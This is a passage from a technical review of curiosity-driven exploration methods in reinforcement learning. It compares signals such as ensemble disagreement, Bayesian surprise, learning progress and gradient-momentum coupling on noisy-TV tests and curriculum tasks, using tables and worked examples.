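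A second test used a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, by which point agents that did not plan were about halfway. One of those agents received the same kind of disagreement reward as MAX but learned from past experience. The gap between that agent and MAX is therefore evidence that planning ahead helps, but it provides little evidence about whether disagreement is a better signal than prediction error.

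Plan2Explore applies the same idea to camera images. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) train a world model that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and five small networks that predict the next compressed image. They train the exploration policy entirely on imagined trajectories, rewarding it for reaching states where the five networks disagree. The agent then follows this policy in the real environment to collect more data.

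After exploring, the Plan2Explore agent receives the reward function for a task and trains a new policy inside its world model. Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated control tasks, with three seeds each. Plan2Explore did better than earlier methods that explore without rewards, and came close to Dreamer, which received the task reward throughout training.

This test is a better measure of learning than the time to a first reward, because an agent can perform a new task from its world model alone only if the model predicts the relevant movements well. Shyam and colleagues used a similar test, in which a simulated runner had to run and flip using models built during exploration. In both tests, the score depends on the quality of both the data and the planner, and it covers only the parts of the world that the chosen tasks involve.

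### Surprise about a hidden variable

In *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021) use a world model with a hidden variable that summarises the next state. One part of the network predicts this variable from the current state and action, and another infers it from the current state, the action and the next state. The reward is the KL divergence between the inferred and predicted distributions. Computing this reward requires neither weight updates nor an ensemble.

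The reward therefore measures a change in belief about a passing state, rather than about the lasting rules that VIME learns. As with the face of the die, there may always be more information to gain as the state changes.

The training objective limits the reward from noise, because it penalises the network for the same divergence that the agent receives as a reward. The network stores a detail of the next state only if this improves its reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. In the simplest linear case, it ignores pure noise whose variance is below a threshold set by the designer. Above the threshold, the noise gives a permanent reward of ½ ln (variance / threshold), or 0.69 nats if the variance is four times the threshold. The method performed well in tests with added noise, but this calculation suggests that its resistance to noise depends on how the designer balances reconstruction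 against the penalty.

Mazzaglia and colleagues compared the curiosity rewards over eight random seeds, without giving the agent a task reward. For each of two control tasks, they divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many bins the agent visited.

| Reward | Mountain Car | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 92% | 73% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | about 60% |
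| Prediction error in learned features | 92% | about 60% |
| VIME | 90% | about 49% |
| Random network distillation | 67% | about 26% |
| Random actions | 15% | about 17% |

The leading methods again performed similarly on Mountain Car. On Half-Cheetah, the new reward led clearly, but prediction error matched disagreement and beat VIME. A closer theoretical connection to information gain did not lead to wider exploration here.

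The researchers also trained agents on eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros. without using the score as a reward. Compared with published results for three versions of prediction error, latent Bayesian surprise had the best average final score in five of the nine games and did about as well in the other four.

### Counting each discovery once

Disagreement scores each step of a plan separately, so an agent can plan to resolve the same uncertainty several times. If it imagines reading the building's floor plan twice, it counts 2.77 nats for each reading, although the second would teach it nothing.

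Conditional information gain (CIG) corrects this double counting. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, use the same five-network ensemble as Plan2Explore, with imagined trajectories of 15 steps. For each step, they record how each network's prediction deviates from the average of all five. If the same networks deviate in the same directions at two steps, the steps probably concern the same unknown. The reward for a step is

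log (disagreement at this step + noise − part explained by earlier steps)

The noise term is estimated from the networks' errors on past data. If the disagreement is 4 and the noise is 1, the reward for the first step is ln 5, or 1.61. A second step with the same disagreement receives a reward of only 0.59, because the first step already accounts for 3.2 of the 4, and a third receives 0.37. A step with an equally large but unrelated disagreement would still receive 1.61.

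With a small ensemble, the full calculation may use up all the available reward in a few steps, because five networks can deviate from their average in only four independent ways over a whole trajectory. Joseph and colleagues therefore reduce the comparison between each pair of steps to a single number, so that every step can contribute something new, but the reward no longer has a guaranteed relationship to information gain. Exploration of a maze stalled early in training without this simplification, and was slower but did not stall without the correction for earlier steps.

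The CIG experiments used five seeds on twelve tasks, seven of them without planted noise. The agents never received a task reward. The comparison with Plan2Explore is unusually well controlled because both agents had the same world model and ensemble and differed only in the reward. The table gives the results for the seven tasks without planted noise. APT rewards states far from others the agent has visited.

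| Task | Result for CIG |
|---|---|
| Seven rooms in a row | about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore |
| Key behind a second door | level with APT, with Plan2Explore behind |
| Locked and blocked doors | about half as many successes as APT |
| Maze with a four-legged robot | covered the maze first |
| Three cubes on a table | widest lead, with Plan2Explore second |
| Puzzle with nine buttons | level with APT and prediction error, ahead of Plan2Explore |
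| Table with buttons, drawer, window and block | slower than Plan2Explore to full coverage |

For each rival method, the estimated probability that CIG outscores it on a randomly chosen one of the twelve tasks is above 0.79. CIG's advantage over Plan2Explore was largest in the maze and with the cubes, where consecutive steps often concern the same gap in the model. The correction did not help on the last task, which most methods covered quickly.

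Joseph and colleagues also measured how evenly the agents spread their visits in the three tasks with rooms and doors. A method that rewards novelty within each episode spread its visits widely but rarely succeeded. Seeking uncertainty in the model worked better in these tasks than spreading visits widely, except with the locked and blocked doors, where APT won. The researchers attribute APT's win to a layout that favours even coverage.

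### Exploring to find a hidden goal

Other recent work uses curiosity while the agent carries out a task. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must reach a goal they can't yet see, such as a fridge elsewhere in a kitchen. A world model generates ten possible futures for each plan. The agent favours plans that bring it close to the goal, with a bonus for variance among the futures.

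In a large simulated maze, the two versions of the method succeeded in 84% and 86% of trials, compared with 64.5% for LeWorldModel, which predicts a single future. Giving LeWorldModel 20 times as many candidate plans raised its success rate only to 74%. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the new method succeeded in 28% to 30% of trials, about the same as the other world models.

Most of the improvement seems to come from predicting several futures rather than from the bonus. In 60 simulated kitchen trials, LeWorldModel succeeded 45% of the time, while one version of the new model reached 71.7% without the bonus and 80% with it. The bonus helped most when the goal was mostly hidden at the start, raising successes from one in six to five in six. When the goal was already in view, successes fell from 21 to 19 out of 22. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that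 can already see its goal has no reason to explore.

Feng and colleagues describe the bonus as motivated by information gain, but the unknown in their calculation is the random seed that generates each future. Knowing the seed makes the prediction certain, so all of the uncertainty counts as information, as it did with the face of the die. The bonus still works in the kitchen because the fridge stays in the same place, and finding it helps the agent plan.

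These experiments again score the agent by whether it reaches a goal. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) instead evaluates curiosity by what a system learns from the data. In its method, DySCOVER, a curiosity signal from a world model guides a robot's policy towards experiences that should improve the robot's vision model. The main test is how accurately the vision model reconstructs unseen images from a separately created set.

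## Experiments that add unlearnable noise on purpose

Most of the tasks in the previous section contain little randomness, so they can't show whether a curiosity signal ignores noise. To test this, researchers add a source of noise to a task and compare how the agent behaves with and without it. The noise may stay in one place, like a television on a wall, or appear when the agent takes a certain action, like pressing a button on a remote control.

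The number of steps an agent spends with the noise directly measures its attraction to the noise. Many papers instead report how far the agent's score or coverage falls when noise is added. This measure is less direct because noise can also lower both without attracting the agent. For example, if pressing the remote control uses up a move, even an agent that presses buttons at random will explore less.

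### Earlier tests

Linke and colleagues reduced the problem to choosing what to learn about. At each step the agent picks one of four numbers to observe, and a separate learner for each number estimates its average. One number is constant, two vary randomly around a fixed average of zero, and the fourth drifts, so there is always more to learn about it. A good agent soon observes the constant less often, then the two noisy numbers, and spends most of its time on the drifting one.

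Whether a reward kept agents sampling the noise depended on the learners. When the learners used a constant step size, rewards for Bayesian surprise and for the size of the change in an estimate both did so, as the theory of inexact updates would predict. The researchers then let each learner adapt its own step size, which shrinks when successive errors keep changing sign, as they do on noise, and stays large when they have the same sign, as they often do on the drifting number. With these learners, rewarding the size of the change gave the lowest average error of any signal, 0.108, compared with 0.292 for squared prediction error.

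Learning progress did less well. Linke and colleagues measured it as the absolute difference between the average errors in two overlapping windows. With constant step sizes, only one of twelve window settings produced the intended behaviour. With adaptive step sizes, none did, and the agent sampled all four numbers about equally. A learner that keeps up with a drifting number is always learning, but its error stays roughly level, so the difference between the two windows is small.

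Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019), in *World Discovery Models*, placed an agent among five rooms with a view of only the 25 squares around it. One outer room contained an object that kept still but started each episode in a new place. Another contained an object that jumped to a random square at every step. Their reward, called NDIGO, uses two predictions of what the agent will see a few steps later:

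reward = surprisal without the latest observation − surprisal with it

Seeing the jumping object doesn't help predict where it will be later, so looking at it brings no reward on average. The table shows how many steps of a 400-step episode the trained agents spent with each object in view. The "learned features" are a compressed description of the image, trained so that the agent's action can be inferred from them.

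| Reward | Still object | Jumping object |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 14 | 25 |
| Prediction error | 0.1 | 158 |
| Learning progress over about two updates | 27 | 23 |
| Prediction error in learned features | 145 | 24 |
| NDIGO, one step ahead | 121 | 19 |
| NDIGO, four steps ahead | 300 | 1 |

The agent rewarded for learning progress ignored the noise but behaved much like the random agent. This is a smaller failure than it seems, because once the world model has learned that one object stays still and the other jumps, it has little left to improve. NDIGO, by contrast, also rewards the agent for finding out where the still object is in the current episode.

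That extra reward has a drawback. In another test, the second object moved one square at a time in a random direction. Its current position helps predict its next one, so agents looking one or two steps ahead watched it for more than 350 of the 400 steps. An agent looking four steps ahead ignored it and spent 290 steps with the still object. But looking further ahead does not always help. In a maze with a jumping object near the start, agents looking one step ahead reached the last room 68% of the time and those looking two steps ahead reached it 82% of the time, but those looking five or ten steps ahead never reached it.

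Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) tested γ-progress, described earlier, in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*. The weights of its older world model are a running average of past weights, so the agent needs to store only one extra model. After each update, the average moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights, so it lags about 2,000 updates behind.

The agent stood in the middle of a room and chose where to look. Some spheres kept still, moved back and forth or wandered at random, while others chased each other, copied each other's movements or played peekaboo with the agent. The researchers tested eight versions of these lifelike behaviours. In seven, the world model learned from fewer observations with the γ-progress reward than with any other reward tested, including random network distillation and ensemble disagreement, and in six it ended up more accurate. But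 the reported error bars cover only the best five of ten runs, which hides how often the method failed. The world model also received the spheres' positions directly instead of extracting them from images.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* keeps prediction error as the reward but subtracts an estimate of the noise. Its network predicts both the next observation and the variance around that prediction:

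reward = squared error − weight × predicted variance

Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25. The variance is also 0.25, so with a weight of 1 the reward is zero. But the pixel earns a reward until the network has learned the variance.

### Learning progress monitoring

The method of Hou and colleagues, learning progress monitoring (LPM), estimates improvement with a second network. The world model predicts the next observation, and its log error is the logarithm of the mean squared error of that prediction. The second network, the error model, predicts the log error that the previous version of the world model would have made in the same situation. The reward is

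reward = predicted log error of the previous world model − log error of the current world model

The agent keeps its recent errors in a fixed-length queue and receives no intrinsic reward until the queue is full. At regular intervals it trains the world model on its stored transitions and the error model on the queue. The queued errors predate the update, so the error model describes the older world model.

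When the agent watches static, positive and negative rewards cancel, as in Schmidhuber's 1991 system. If the error has halved since the previous version, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69, whether the error fell from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.004 to 0.002. Because of the logarithm, a tiny improvement in an already accurate prediction can be rewarded as much as a large improvement in a poor one.

An agent could instead save the old world model and test the old and new models on the same observation, as Achiam and Sastry did. On static, two nearly identical models make nearly identical errors, so the difference between their errors stays close to zero on every frame. The LPM reward also varies with the random noise in each frame. This variation mostly averages out in an image with thousands of pixels, but not in an observation of two numbers.

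#### Digits and a maze

Hou and colleagues first measured the reward without an agent, using images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image again, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With LPM, the rewards for the two cases were similar from the start and reached zero after about 150 training steps. With the method that subtracts estimated noise, they took about 400 steps to reach zero, and for part of that time the reward was higher for the random digits. A third method, EDT, rewards observations that seem many steps away from anything else in the episode, and its reward stayed higher for the random digits.

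The next experiment used a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, which the agent saw as colour images. In one noisy version, a wall of the middle room showed random pixels. In the other, choosing to stand still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The researchers ran each method ten times and counted the positions the agent visited.

| Version of the maze | Positions visited with LPM | Best method |
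|---|---|---|
| No added noise | about 1,269 | EDT, with 1,276 |
| Wall of random pixels | 1,434 | LPM |
| Random photograph on standing still | 1,340 | LPM |

The figure of 1,269 is calculated from LPM's average of 1,347.6 over the three versions. LPM led in both noisy versions, but its overall margin was modest, as the second-best method averaged about 1,252. LPM also visited 13% more positions with the noisy wall than without it. Nothing in the method explains why noise should help, so some of the differences between versions may come from chance or from the change in the room's appearance.

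#### MountainCar

The MountainCar test divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control, and whenever it set this above zero, the car froze and the agent saw random numbers. The table gives the average and spread over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
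| LPM | 76.5% ± 9.1 | 67.0% ± 14.6 | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% ± 2.0 | 61.0% ± 5.0 | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% ± 13.6 | 53.5% ± 10.5 | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% ± 14.5 | 28.0% ± 10.1 | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% ± 12.3 | 13.2% ± 4.6 | 60.0% |
| Scaled distance between successive states | 89.2% ± 3.4 | 32.5% ± 11.3 | 63.6% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% ± 5.1 | 12.8% ± 3.2 | 85.9% |

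LPM ranked fifth of seven without noise and first with it. Its lead over ensemble disagreement under noise was 6 percentage points, and the spreads overlap. If the ± values are standard deviations, the standard error of that lead is about 7 points, so five runs are too few to establish which method explores more under noise.

The evidence that LPM loses less coverage than the ensemble is somewhat stronger. LPM's coverage fell by 9.5 points and the ensemble's by 30.2, a difference of about 21 points with a standard error of about 8. However, the drop does not measure only attraction to the noise, because an agent that set the extra control at random would spend half its steps frozen. The table includes no such agent for comparison.

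#### Atari games

In the Atari test, the researchers gave each game two extra idle actions. In the noisy version, any idle action replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. A method that rewards the distance between successive states had the best score in Space Invaders without noise, but its score fell to zero with noise.

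These averages cover 128 random seeds, far more than in MountainCar. But the agents also received the game's own reward, which gave them a reason to leave the noise. The games therefore test whether noise spoils a bonus when the agent also has a task. In the maze, the agent had nothing else to pursue.

LPM also did well in Montezuma's Revenge without added noise. It first scored within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

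### What the theorem about LPM proves

Hou and colleagues call their reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. By information gain they mean the divergence from prior to posterior after the data have arrived, which is Bayesian surprise. Their theorem imagines an agent with a belief over the possible weights of its world model. It assumes that the log probability of the data under any given weights is

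−c × log error + a constant

For n data points with bell-curve errors, c is n/2. The theorem's reward is the average log error under the prior minus the log error of the best-fitting weights. Hou and colleagues prove that

reward ≥ Bayesian surprise / c

and, under a mild extra condition, that the reward is zero exactly when the Bayesian surprise is zero.

Writing out the terms that the proof drops turns the inequality into an equation:

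c × reward = KL(posterior ‖ prior) + KL(prior ‖ posterior) + fitting gap

The fitting gap is the log probability of the data under the best weights minus the average log probability under the posterior. The bound holds because no term can be negative. But the second and third terms can be large when the first, the Bayesian surprise, is small.

The reward is not a monotone function of Bayesian surprise. In an example with c = 1, two agents each consider two hypotheses, A and B. The first agent gives them equal probability and sees data 1,000 times as probable under A as under B, so its reward is 3.45 and its Bayesian surprise is 0.69 nats. The second gives A a probability of only 0.1 and sees data 20 times as probable under A as under B, so its reward is 2.70 and its Bayesian surprise is 1.00 nats. The first agent received the larger reward even though its beliefs changed less. The theorem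 establishes a lower bound and a shared zero point, which is a weaker result than "monotone" suggests.

The bound is also in the wrong direction for resisting noise. It guarantees a substantial reward when the agent learns a lot. To resist noise, the reward must be almost zero when the agent learns almost nothing, and the theorem guarantees this only when the agent learns exactly nothing.

The theorem's reward also differs from the one the agent receives. It averages over a belief about weights, while the error model averages over the recent errors of a single earlier network. It also measures the fit to data that the weights have already learned from, while LPM scores each new observation before training on it. Support for LPM's resistance to noise therefore comes from the experiments and from the argument that the average error on static stops falling.

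A second theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary. According to the theorem, comparing the new weights with a single earlier set could give a negative reward even though the agent has learned something. This can happen only if the earlier weights fit the data better than the new ones. Hou and colleagues recommend using the best-fitting weights as the new ones, which makes this impossible.

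### Gradient-momentum coupling

Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, distinguish learning from noise by looking at the world model's weights rather than at improvement in its predictions. Each training example has a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of its push on every weight. Momentum is a running average of recent gradients. Noise pushes a weight up as often as down, so its pushes cancel in the average, while learnable examples keep pushing the same way.

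To compute the reward for an example, gradient-momentum coupling (GMC) takes these steps:

1. For each weight, multiply the example's gradient by the momentum and drop the sign.
2. Divide by the running average of the squared gradient, or by a minimum based on the typical size of the weight if that is larger.
3. Add up the results for all weights and divide by the square root of the number of weights.

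Suppose one weight receives a steady push of 0.2. Its momentum is 0.2 and its average squared gradient is 0.04, so an example scores 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.04 = 1. Another weight receives random pushes of +1 and −1, each five times as strong. Blad and colleagues average over roughly the last 1,000 batches, so this weight's momentum is typically about 0.018 and an example scores only about 0.018.

The example keeps the noise and the learnable material on separate weights, but in a real network they share many weights. Because the score ignores the sign, a strong random push on a weight that is changing for another reason also earns a reward. Noise may therefore attract the agent while its network is learning something else.

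#### Noisy labels

Blad and colleagues tested the signals with an image classifier and a policy that chose which group of images to train on next. They split the ten image classes into groups of one, two, three and four. Each time the classifier trained on an image, it received a label drawn at random from the classes in that image's group. The share of wrong labels therefore ranged from 0% in the one-class group to 75% in the four-class group, and training could not reduce this noise.

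In a second version without this noise, each image received one random label from its group and kept it, so the classifier could in principle memorise every label. The table gives the average loss over all of training for 20 seeds, relative to choosing uniformly at random (lower is better). CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Signal | Noisy labels, CIFAR-10 | Noisy labels, MNIST | Fixed labels, CIFAR-10 | Fixed labels, MNIST |
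|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Squared size of the gradient | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Change in a group's average loss | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| GMC | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.96 |

With noisy labels, prediction error led the policy to train on the noisiest group. GMC spread training almost evenly across the groups, so it did no better than a policy that ignored the signal. Once the classifier had learned the noise-free group, GMC chose that group slightly less often than the others. At that point the momentum was small for every group, but the gradients were small only for the noise-free images.

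The change in average loss, the simplest form of learning progress in the table, is the absolute difference between a group's losses in successive rounds of training, divided by the number of examples. It resisted noise about as well as GMC without requiring access to the network's internals. However, the policy's preferences swung back and forth with this signal, and on CIFAR-10 with fixed labels, learning was slower than with any other signal in the table.

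In that noise-free version, GMC favoured groups whose loss was falling fast. In a reshuffled version of the test, one group began as the easiest of the larger groups and ended as the hardest. GMC chose it briefly at the start, then again in the middle of training, when there was little left to learn from the other groups. This order did not speed up learning on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, using plain prediction error worked better. When everything is learnable, choosing the group with the largest error may work as well as choosing the one that is improving fastest.

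#### Rooms and doors

The last test used MiniGrid MultiRoom, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent must open a series of doors to reach a goal. The unpredictability came from the agent's narrow view rather than from added noise, since turning reveals squares that the previous image didn't show. Blad and colleagues compared an agent without a bonus, one rewarded for prediction error in learned features, and one that used the same features but had GMC as the reward. They ran each agent with 50 seeds.

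With two rooms, rewarding prediction error slightly reduced the agent's score compared with no bonus. With three and four rooms, both bonuses helped, and GMC helped more. With six rooms, the prediction-error agent did barely better than the agent with no bonus, while the GMC agent still solved the task. The prediction-error agent spent most of its steps turning.

Both bonuses had the same weight but not necessarily the same typical size, so part of the gap could come from a bonus that was too large or too small. But bonus size cannot explain why turning accounted for a larger share of the intrinsic reward under prediction error than under GMC in all four worlds.

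An agent that remembered the room could also predict some of what a turn reveals, whereas it could not predict static. The noise in this test depends on the limits of the world model, which makes it closer to the digits of pi than to a coin toss.

### How quickly each signal loses interest in noise

Curiosity signals that should eventually stop rewarding noise can take different amounts of time to do so. Suppose a learner predicts a random number with a variance of 1 by averaging n past values. Its expected squared error is 1 + 1/n, so one more observation reduces the error by about 1/n². If several learners each average their own n values, their predictions differ with a variance of about 1/n. After 100 observations, the expected progress is about 0.0001, while the disagreement is about 0.01. A reward for progress can therefore fade sooner than one for disagreement, provided the agent can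 measure progress accurately.

Within its limits, the digit experiment fits this picture, since LPM treated both kinds of transition alike from the start. GMC also kept the policy from moving quickly toward the noise. Subtracting estimated noise worked only after the network had learned to predict the amount of noise. Ensemble disagreement stops rewarding noise only if the ensemble's members converge on the same average. Kim and colleagues argue that they don't for complicated targets, so noise can continue to attract the policy.

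Ensembles also struggled when Furutanpey and Dustdar tested them in two worlds. In one, the agent had to catch butterflies that moved at random, and in the other it had to find the exit of a fixed maze. Over 15 runs, the ensemble agent caught 1.7 butterflies per episode, fewer than the 2.3 caught by an agent moving at random, though it did reach the maze exit. An agent using random network distillation caught 3.3 and also reached the exit.

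These results are weaker evidence about attraction to noise than a matched pair of tasks would give, because the worlds differ in much more than randomness. An agent rewarded for gaining information also has no particular reason to catch a butterfly. Furutanpey and Dustdar's own agent caught 3.5, but the disagreement part of its reward was close to zero, so in practice it relied on visit counts.

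### Noise that the tests leave out

The noise in most of these experiments is easy to recognise because it is independent from one moment to the next, its statistics never change, and it comes from one object, label group or action. Experiments with LPM used only random pixels, pictures and numbers. Nobody has tested LPM or GMC on a wandering object, the kind of noise that attracted NDIGO at short range. A world model quickly learns that such an object will stay near its last position, so a reward for progress should fade. γ-progress did well in a room with a wandering sphere, which supports this, but the agent received the sphere's exact position.

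Slow changes in the noise may be harder to ignore. If a television changes channel every hour, the world model has to learn each channel's typical brightness and colours, and each change brings a new burst of learning progress. In the test by Linke and colleagues, it was right to follow a drifting number because the score counted accuracy on it. For an agent with other things to learn, the same number might be a distraction.

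Noise can also cover something worth learning. A robot that has to learn about an object in flickering light, for example, can't solve the problem by looking elsewhere. The noisy checkerboard of Elmoznino and colleagues, described earlier, is one of the few tests of this, but its noise never moved and the agent had trained on the same pattern.

None of the signals distinguishes useful knowledge from trivia. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that GMC rewards memorisation. An agent rewarded for learning progress could keep watching a television that showed an endless series of new but learnable patterns, because learning each one would bring more reward.

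## Experiments that choose training tasks by learning progress

In most of the experiments so far, the agent received the curiosity signal as a reward for its actions. Learning progress can also be used to choose what a learner practises next. A training program, usually called a teacher, picks a task from a pool, lets the learner practise it, and measures how much the learner improved. It then favours tasks that have recently brought improvement. The learner trains on each task in the ordinary way and never receives the progress signal, so it can't gain reward by failing on purpose. A poor signal can still lead the teacher to waste practice on tasks that are trivial, impossible or random.

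Researchers usually treat the teacher's choice of task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The tasks correspond to the machines, and the learner's measured progress corresponds to the payout. The progress each task produces changes as the learner improves, so the teacher has to keep trying tasks that have produced none so far.

### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

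The robotics work behind these teachers started without a list of tasks, so the robot had to divide up its own experience. Oudeyer and Kaplan explain in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* why this division matters. If a robot bumped into a wall with unpredictable results and then stopped to look at the wall, it would seem to make progress because its errors would fall, like the earlier agent that turned from static to a dark wall. They therefore compare errors only within similar situations.

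The method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), works in five steps:

1. The robot stores each experience, which consists of its sensor readings, its action and what happened next. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds 250 experiences, the robot splits it in two. It cuts at the sensor or motor value that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.
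3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
4. The progress of a region is the recent fall in its average error.
5. The robot generates possible actions, looks up the region each belongs to, and takes the action whose region shows the fastest fall. Some of the time it acts at random instead.

The regions serve as tasks, and the robot moves between them as progress in each one rises and falls. It looks only one step ahead, so it can't plan a route to a distant region.

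In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) tested the method on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker. The robot had to predict its distance to a toy. When the robot played a low sound, the toy moved at random. A high sound made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. A middle sound made the toy stand still, and the distance then depended on how the robot drove. The robot first concentrated on high sounds, then moved on to middle ones, and rarely played low ones.

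Over 100 runs, the IAC robot learned to predict the effects of driving about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. The random robot was ahead at first, because a third of its sounds fell in the middle range while the IAC robot was still practising in the easy range. After about 3,000 actions, the IAC robot switched and spent 85% of its time on middle sounds. Its advantage therefore came largely from practising with those sounds more often. A robot that sought the largest prediction error also learned more slowly than the IAC robot.

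### The robot playground

In a second experiment, the researchers put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with several toys. It could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch to bite, and it set the direction, strength or depth of each movement. Three sensors told it whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. The robot didn't know that only one toy could be bitten, or that it had to face a toy to notice it swinging. In a typical run, its behaviour went through these stages:

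1. It tried all its movements at random and rarely achieved anything.
2. It stopped biting and bashing, and only looked around.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It bashed without looking in any particular direction.
5. It looked around one of the toys, which moved in and out of view.
6. It repeatedly bit the toy that could be bitten.
7. It repeatedly bashed the toy that could swing.

Each run on the real robot took most of a day. To collect more runs, Oudeyer and colleagues trained a model on several thousand recorded actions and used it to simulate the robot under IAC's control 200 times. In 34% of these runs, looking came first, and biting and bashing each went through an unsuccessful stage before a successful one. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run and of successful bashing in 78%.

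The designers did not program this order, but it depends on the movements they provided. The robot has to choose two numbers to look, three to bite and four to bash, and it usually took up the movements in that order. The playground experiment did not compare learning progress with random action or another curiosity signal, so it shows that learning progress can organise behaviour into stages, but not that the stages speed up learning.

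### Prediction gain and complexity gain

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues compared learning speeds in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017). Their teacher draws a batch of examples from one task, trains the network on it, and computes a progress signal. It divides the signal by the time the batch took to process, rescales the result, and passes it to a bandit algorithm as a reward. The algorithm favours tasks with high rewards but picks a task at random 5% of the time.

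The simplest signal compares the network's error before and after a training step:

prediction gain = error on the batch before training on it − error on the same batch afterwards

Prediction gain overestimates progress on noisy tasks because it measures the error on the same batch the learner has just trained on. Suppose a learner predicts a number that is +1 or −1 at random. Its estimate is 0, the best possible, and it moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome. After seeing +1, its estimate is 0.1, and its squared error on that outcome falls from 1 to 0.81. The prediction gain is 0.19, although the learner has become slightly worse at predicting the next number. Graves and colleagues show that for small training steps, the average prediction gain equals true progress plus a term that grows with the variation among the task's gradients. Measuring the error on a second batch from the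 same task removes this bias, giving an average gain of −0.01 in the example, but it makes the signal noisier.

Complexity gain measures how much information the network gains. As in VIME, the network stores a bell curve for each weight. Training penalises the divergence between these curves and a prior, so the curves should move away from the prior only where the improvement in predictions outweighs the penalty. Complexity gain is the increase in that divergence after a training step. Unlike VIME's reward, which counts any change in the curves, complexity gain is negative when a change brings them back towards the prior.

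The first test used text from 11 sources that imitated the King James Bible. The simplest source used no context, while the most structured one based each letter on the ten before it. Training guided by several complexity signals moved quickly to the most structured source, and training guided by prediction gain moved toward it more slowly. Both kinds of signal therefore steered training toward structure rather than noise, but the test didn't need a schedule, because training on the most structured source from the start was the fastest way to learn it.

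The other two tests measured whether a schedule helped, with ten runs for each signal.

| Tasks | Signals that beat uniform sampling | Signals that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a sequence a given number of times (169 tasks) | Complexity gain estimated from its slope, about twice as fast; prediction gain, somewhat faster | Complexity gain measured directly, close to uniform; squared gradient size, much worse |
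| Answer simple questions about short stories (20 types) | Prediction gain, faster and with more types solved; the fresh-batch version, by less | Complexity gain estimated from its slope, ahead early and slightly behind later; the rest, equal or worse |

In the copying test, a network trained only on the hardest task, 13 repeats of a 13-item sequence, learned nothing. The successful complexity schedule started with short sequences repeated many times, then moved to long sequences repeated a few times, so it introduced the two kinds of difficulty one at a time.

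The best signal depended on the tasks and on how the network trained, and several signals did worse than uniform sampling. Graves and colleagues call uniform sampling a "surprisingly strong benchmark". They suggest that even when every task gets the same number of examples, the tasks on which a network is improving fastest produce the gradients that dominate its training. Uniform sampling would then already focus learning on those tasks, and a teacher could save only the time spent on the others.

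### Walkers on impossible tracks

A schedule can help more in reinforcement learning, because an agent that never succeeds at a task may get nothing to learn from. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) trained an agent to find a target in a series of five Minecraft mazes, from a single room to four rooms separated by lava and walls. The agent made no progress when trained only on the last maze, and it learned slowly when trained on an even mix. An automatic schedule did about as well as one the researchers designed by hand.

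Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, studied tasks that vary continuously instead of forming a list. Their teacher algorithm set the average height and spacing of the stumps on a track that a simulated walker had to cross. After each attempt, it found the most similar earlier track and used the absolute difference between the two scores as its measure of learning progress. It then clustered the 250 latest tracks by stump height, spacing and progress, and drew the next track from a cluster with high progress, except for a fifth of the tracks, which it chose at random.

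The researchers then raised the maximum stump height, which added more impossible tracks to the pool, but always tested the walkers on the original range. The table gives the percentage of test tracks that the standard two-legged walker mastered, averaged over 32 runs. The method in the second row is a later version of IAC.

| Teacher | Stumps up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute progress, clusters | 39.6 | 38.6 | 34.3 |
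| Absolute progress, regions | 32.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| Random tracks | 18.2 | 17.4 | 12.6 |

The cluster method mastered 2.2 times as many tracks as random choice in the original pool and 2.7 times as many in the pool with the most impossible tracks. The region method's performance fell by more than a third, so a progress signal limits the harm from impossible tasks only if the teacher can locate the progress precisely.

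The walker's body affected the result as much as the teacher did. With a four-legged walker, which could master nearly every track, random choice worked as well as any progress-based method. With a short-legged walker, for which most tracks were impossible, the cluster method reached 14.9%, more than random choice, but a hand-made schedule exceeded 20%. The schedule had the advantage of being designed to start on the easiest tracks, while the progress-based teacher had to find the few possible tracks by chance.

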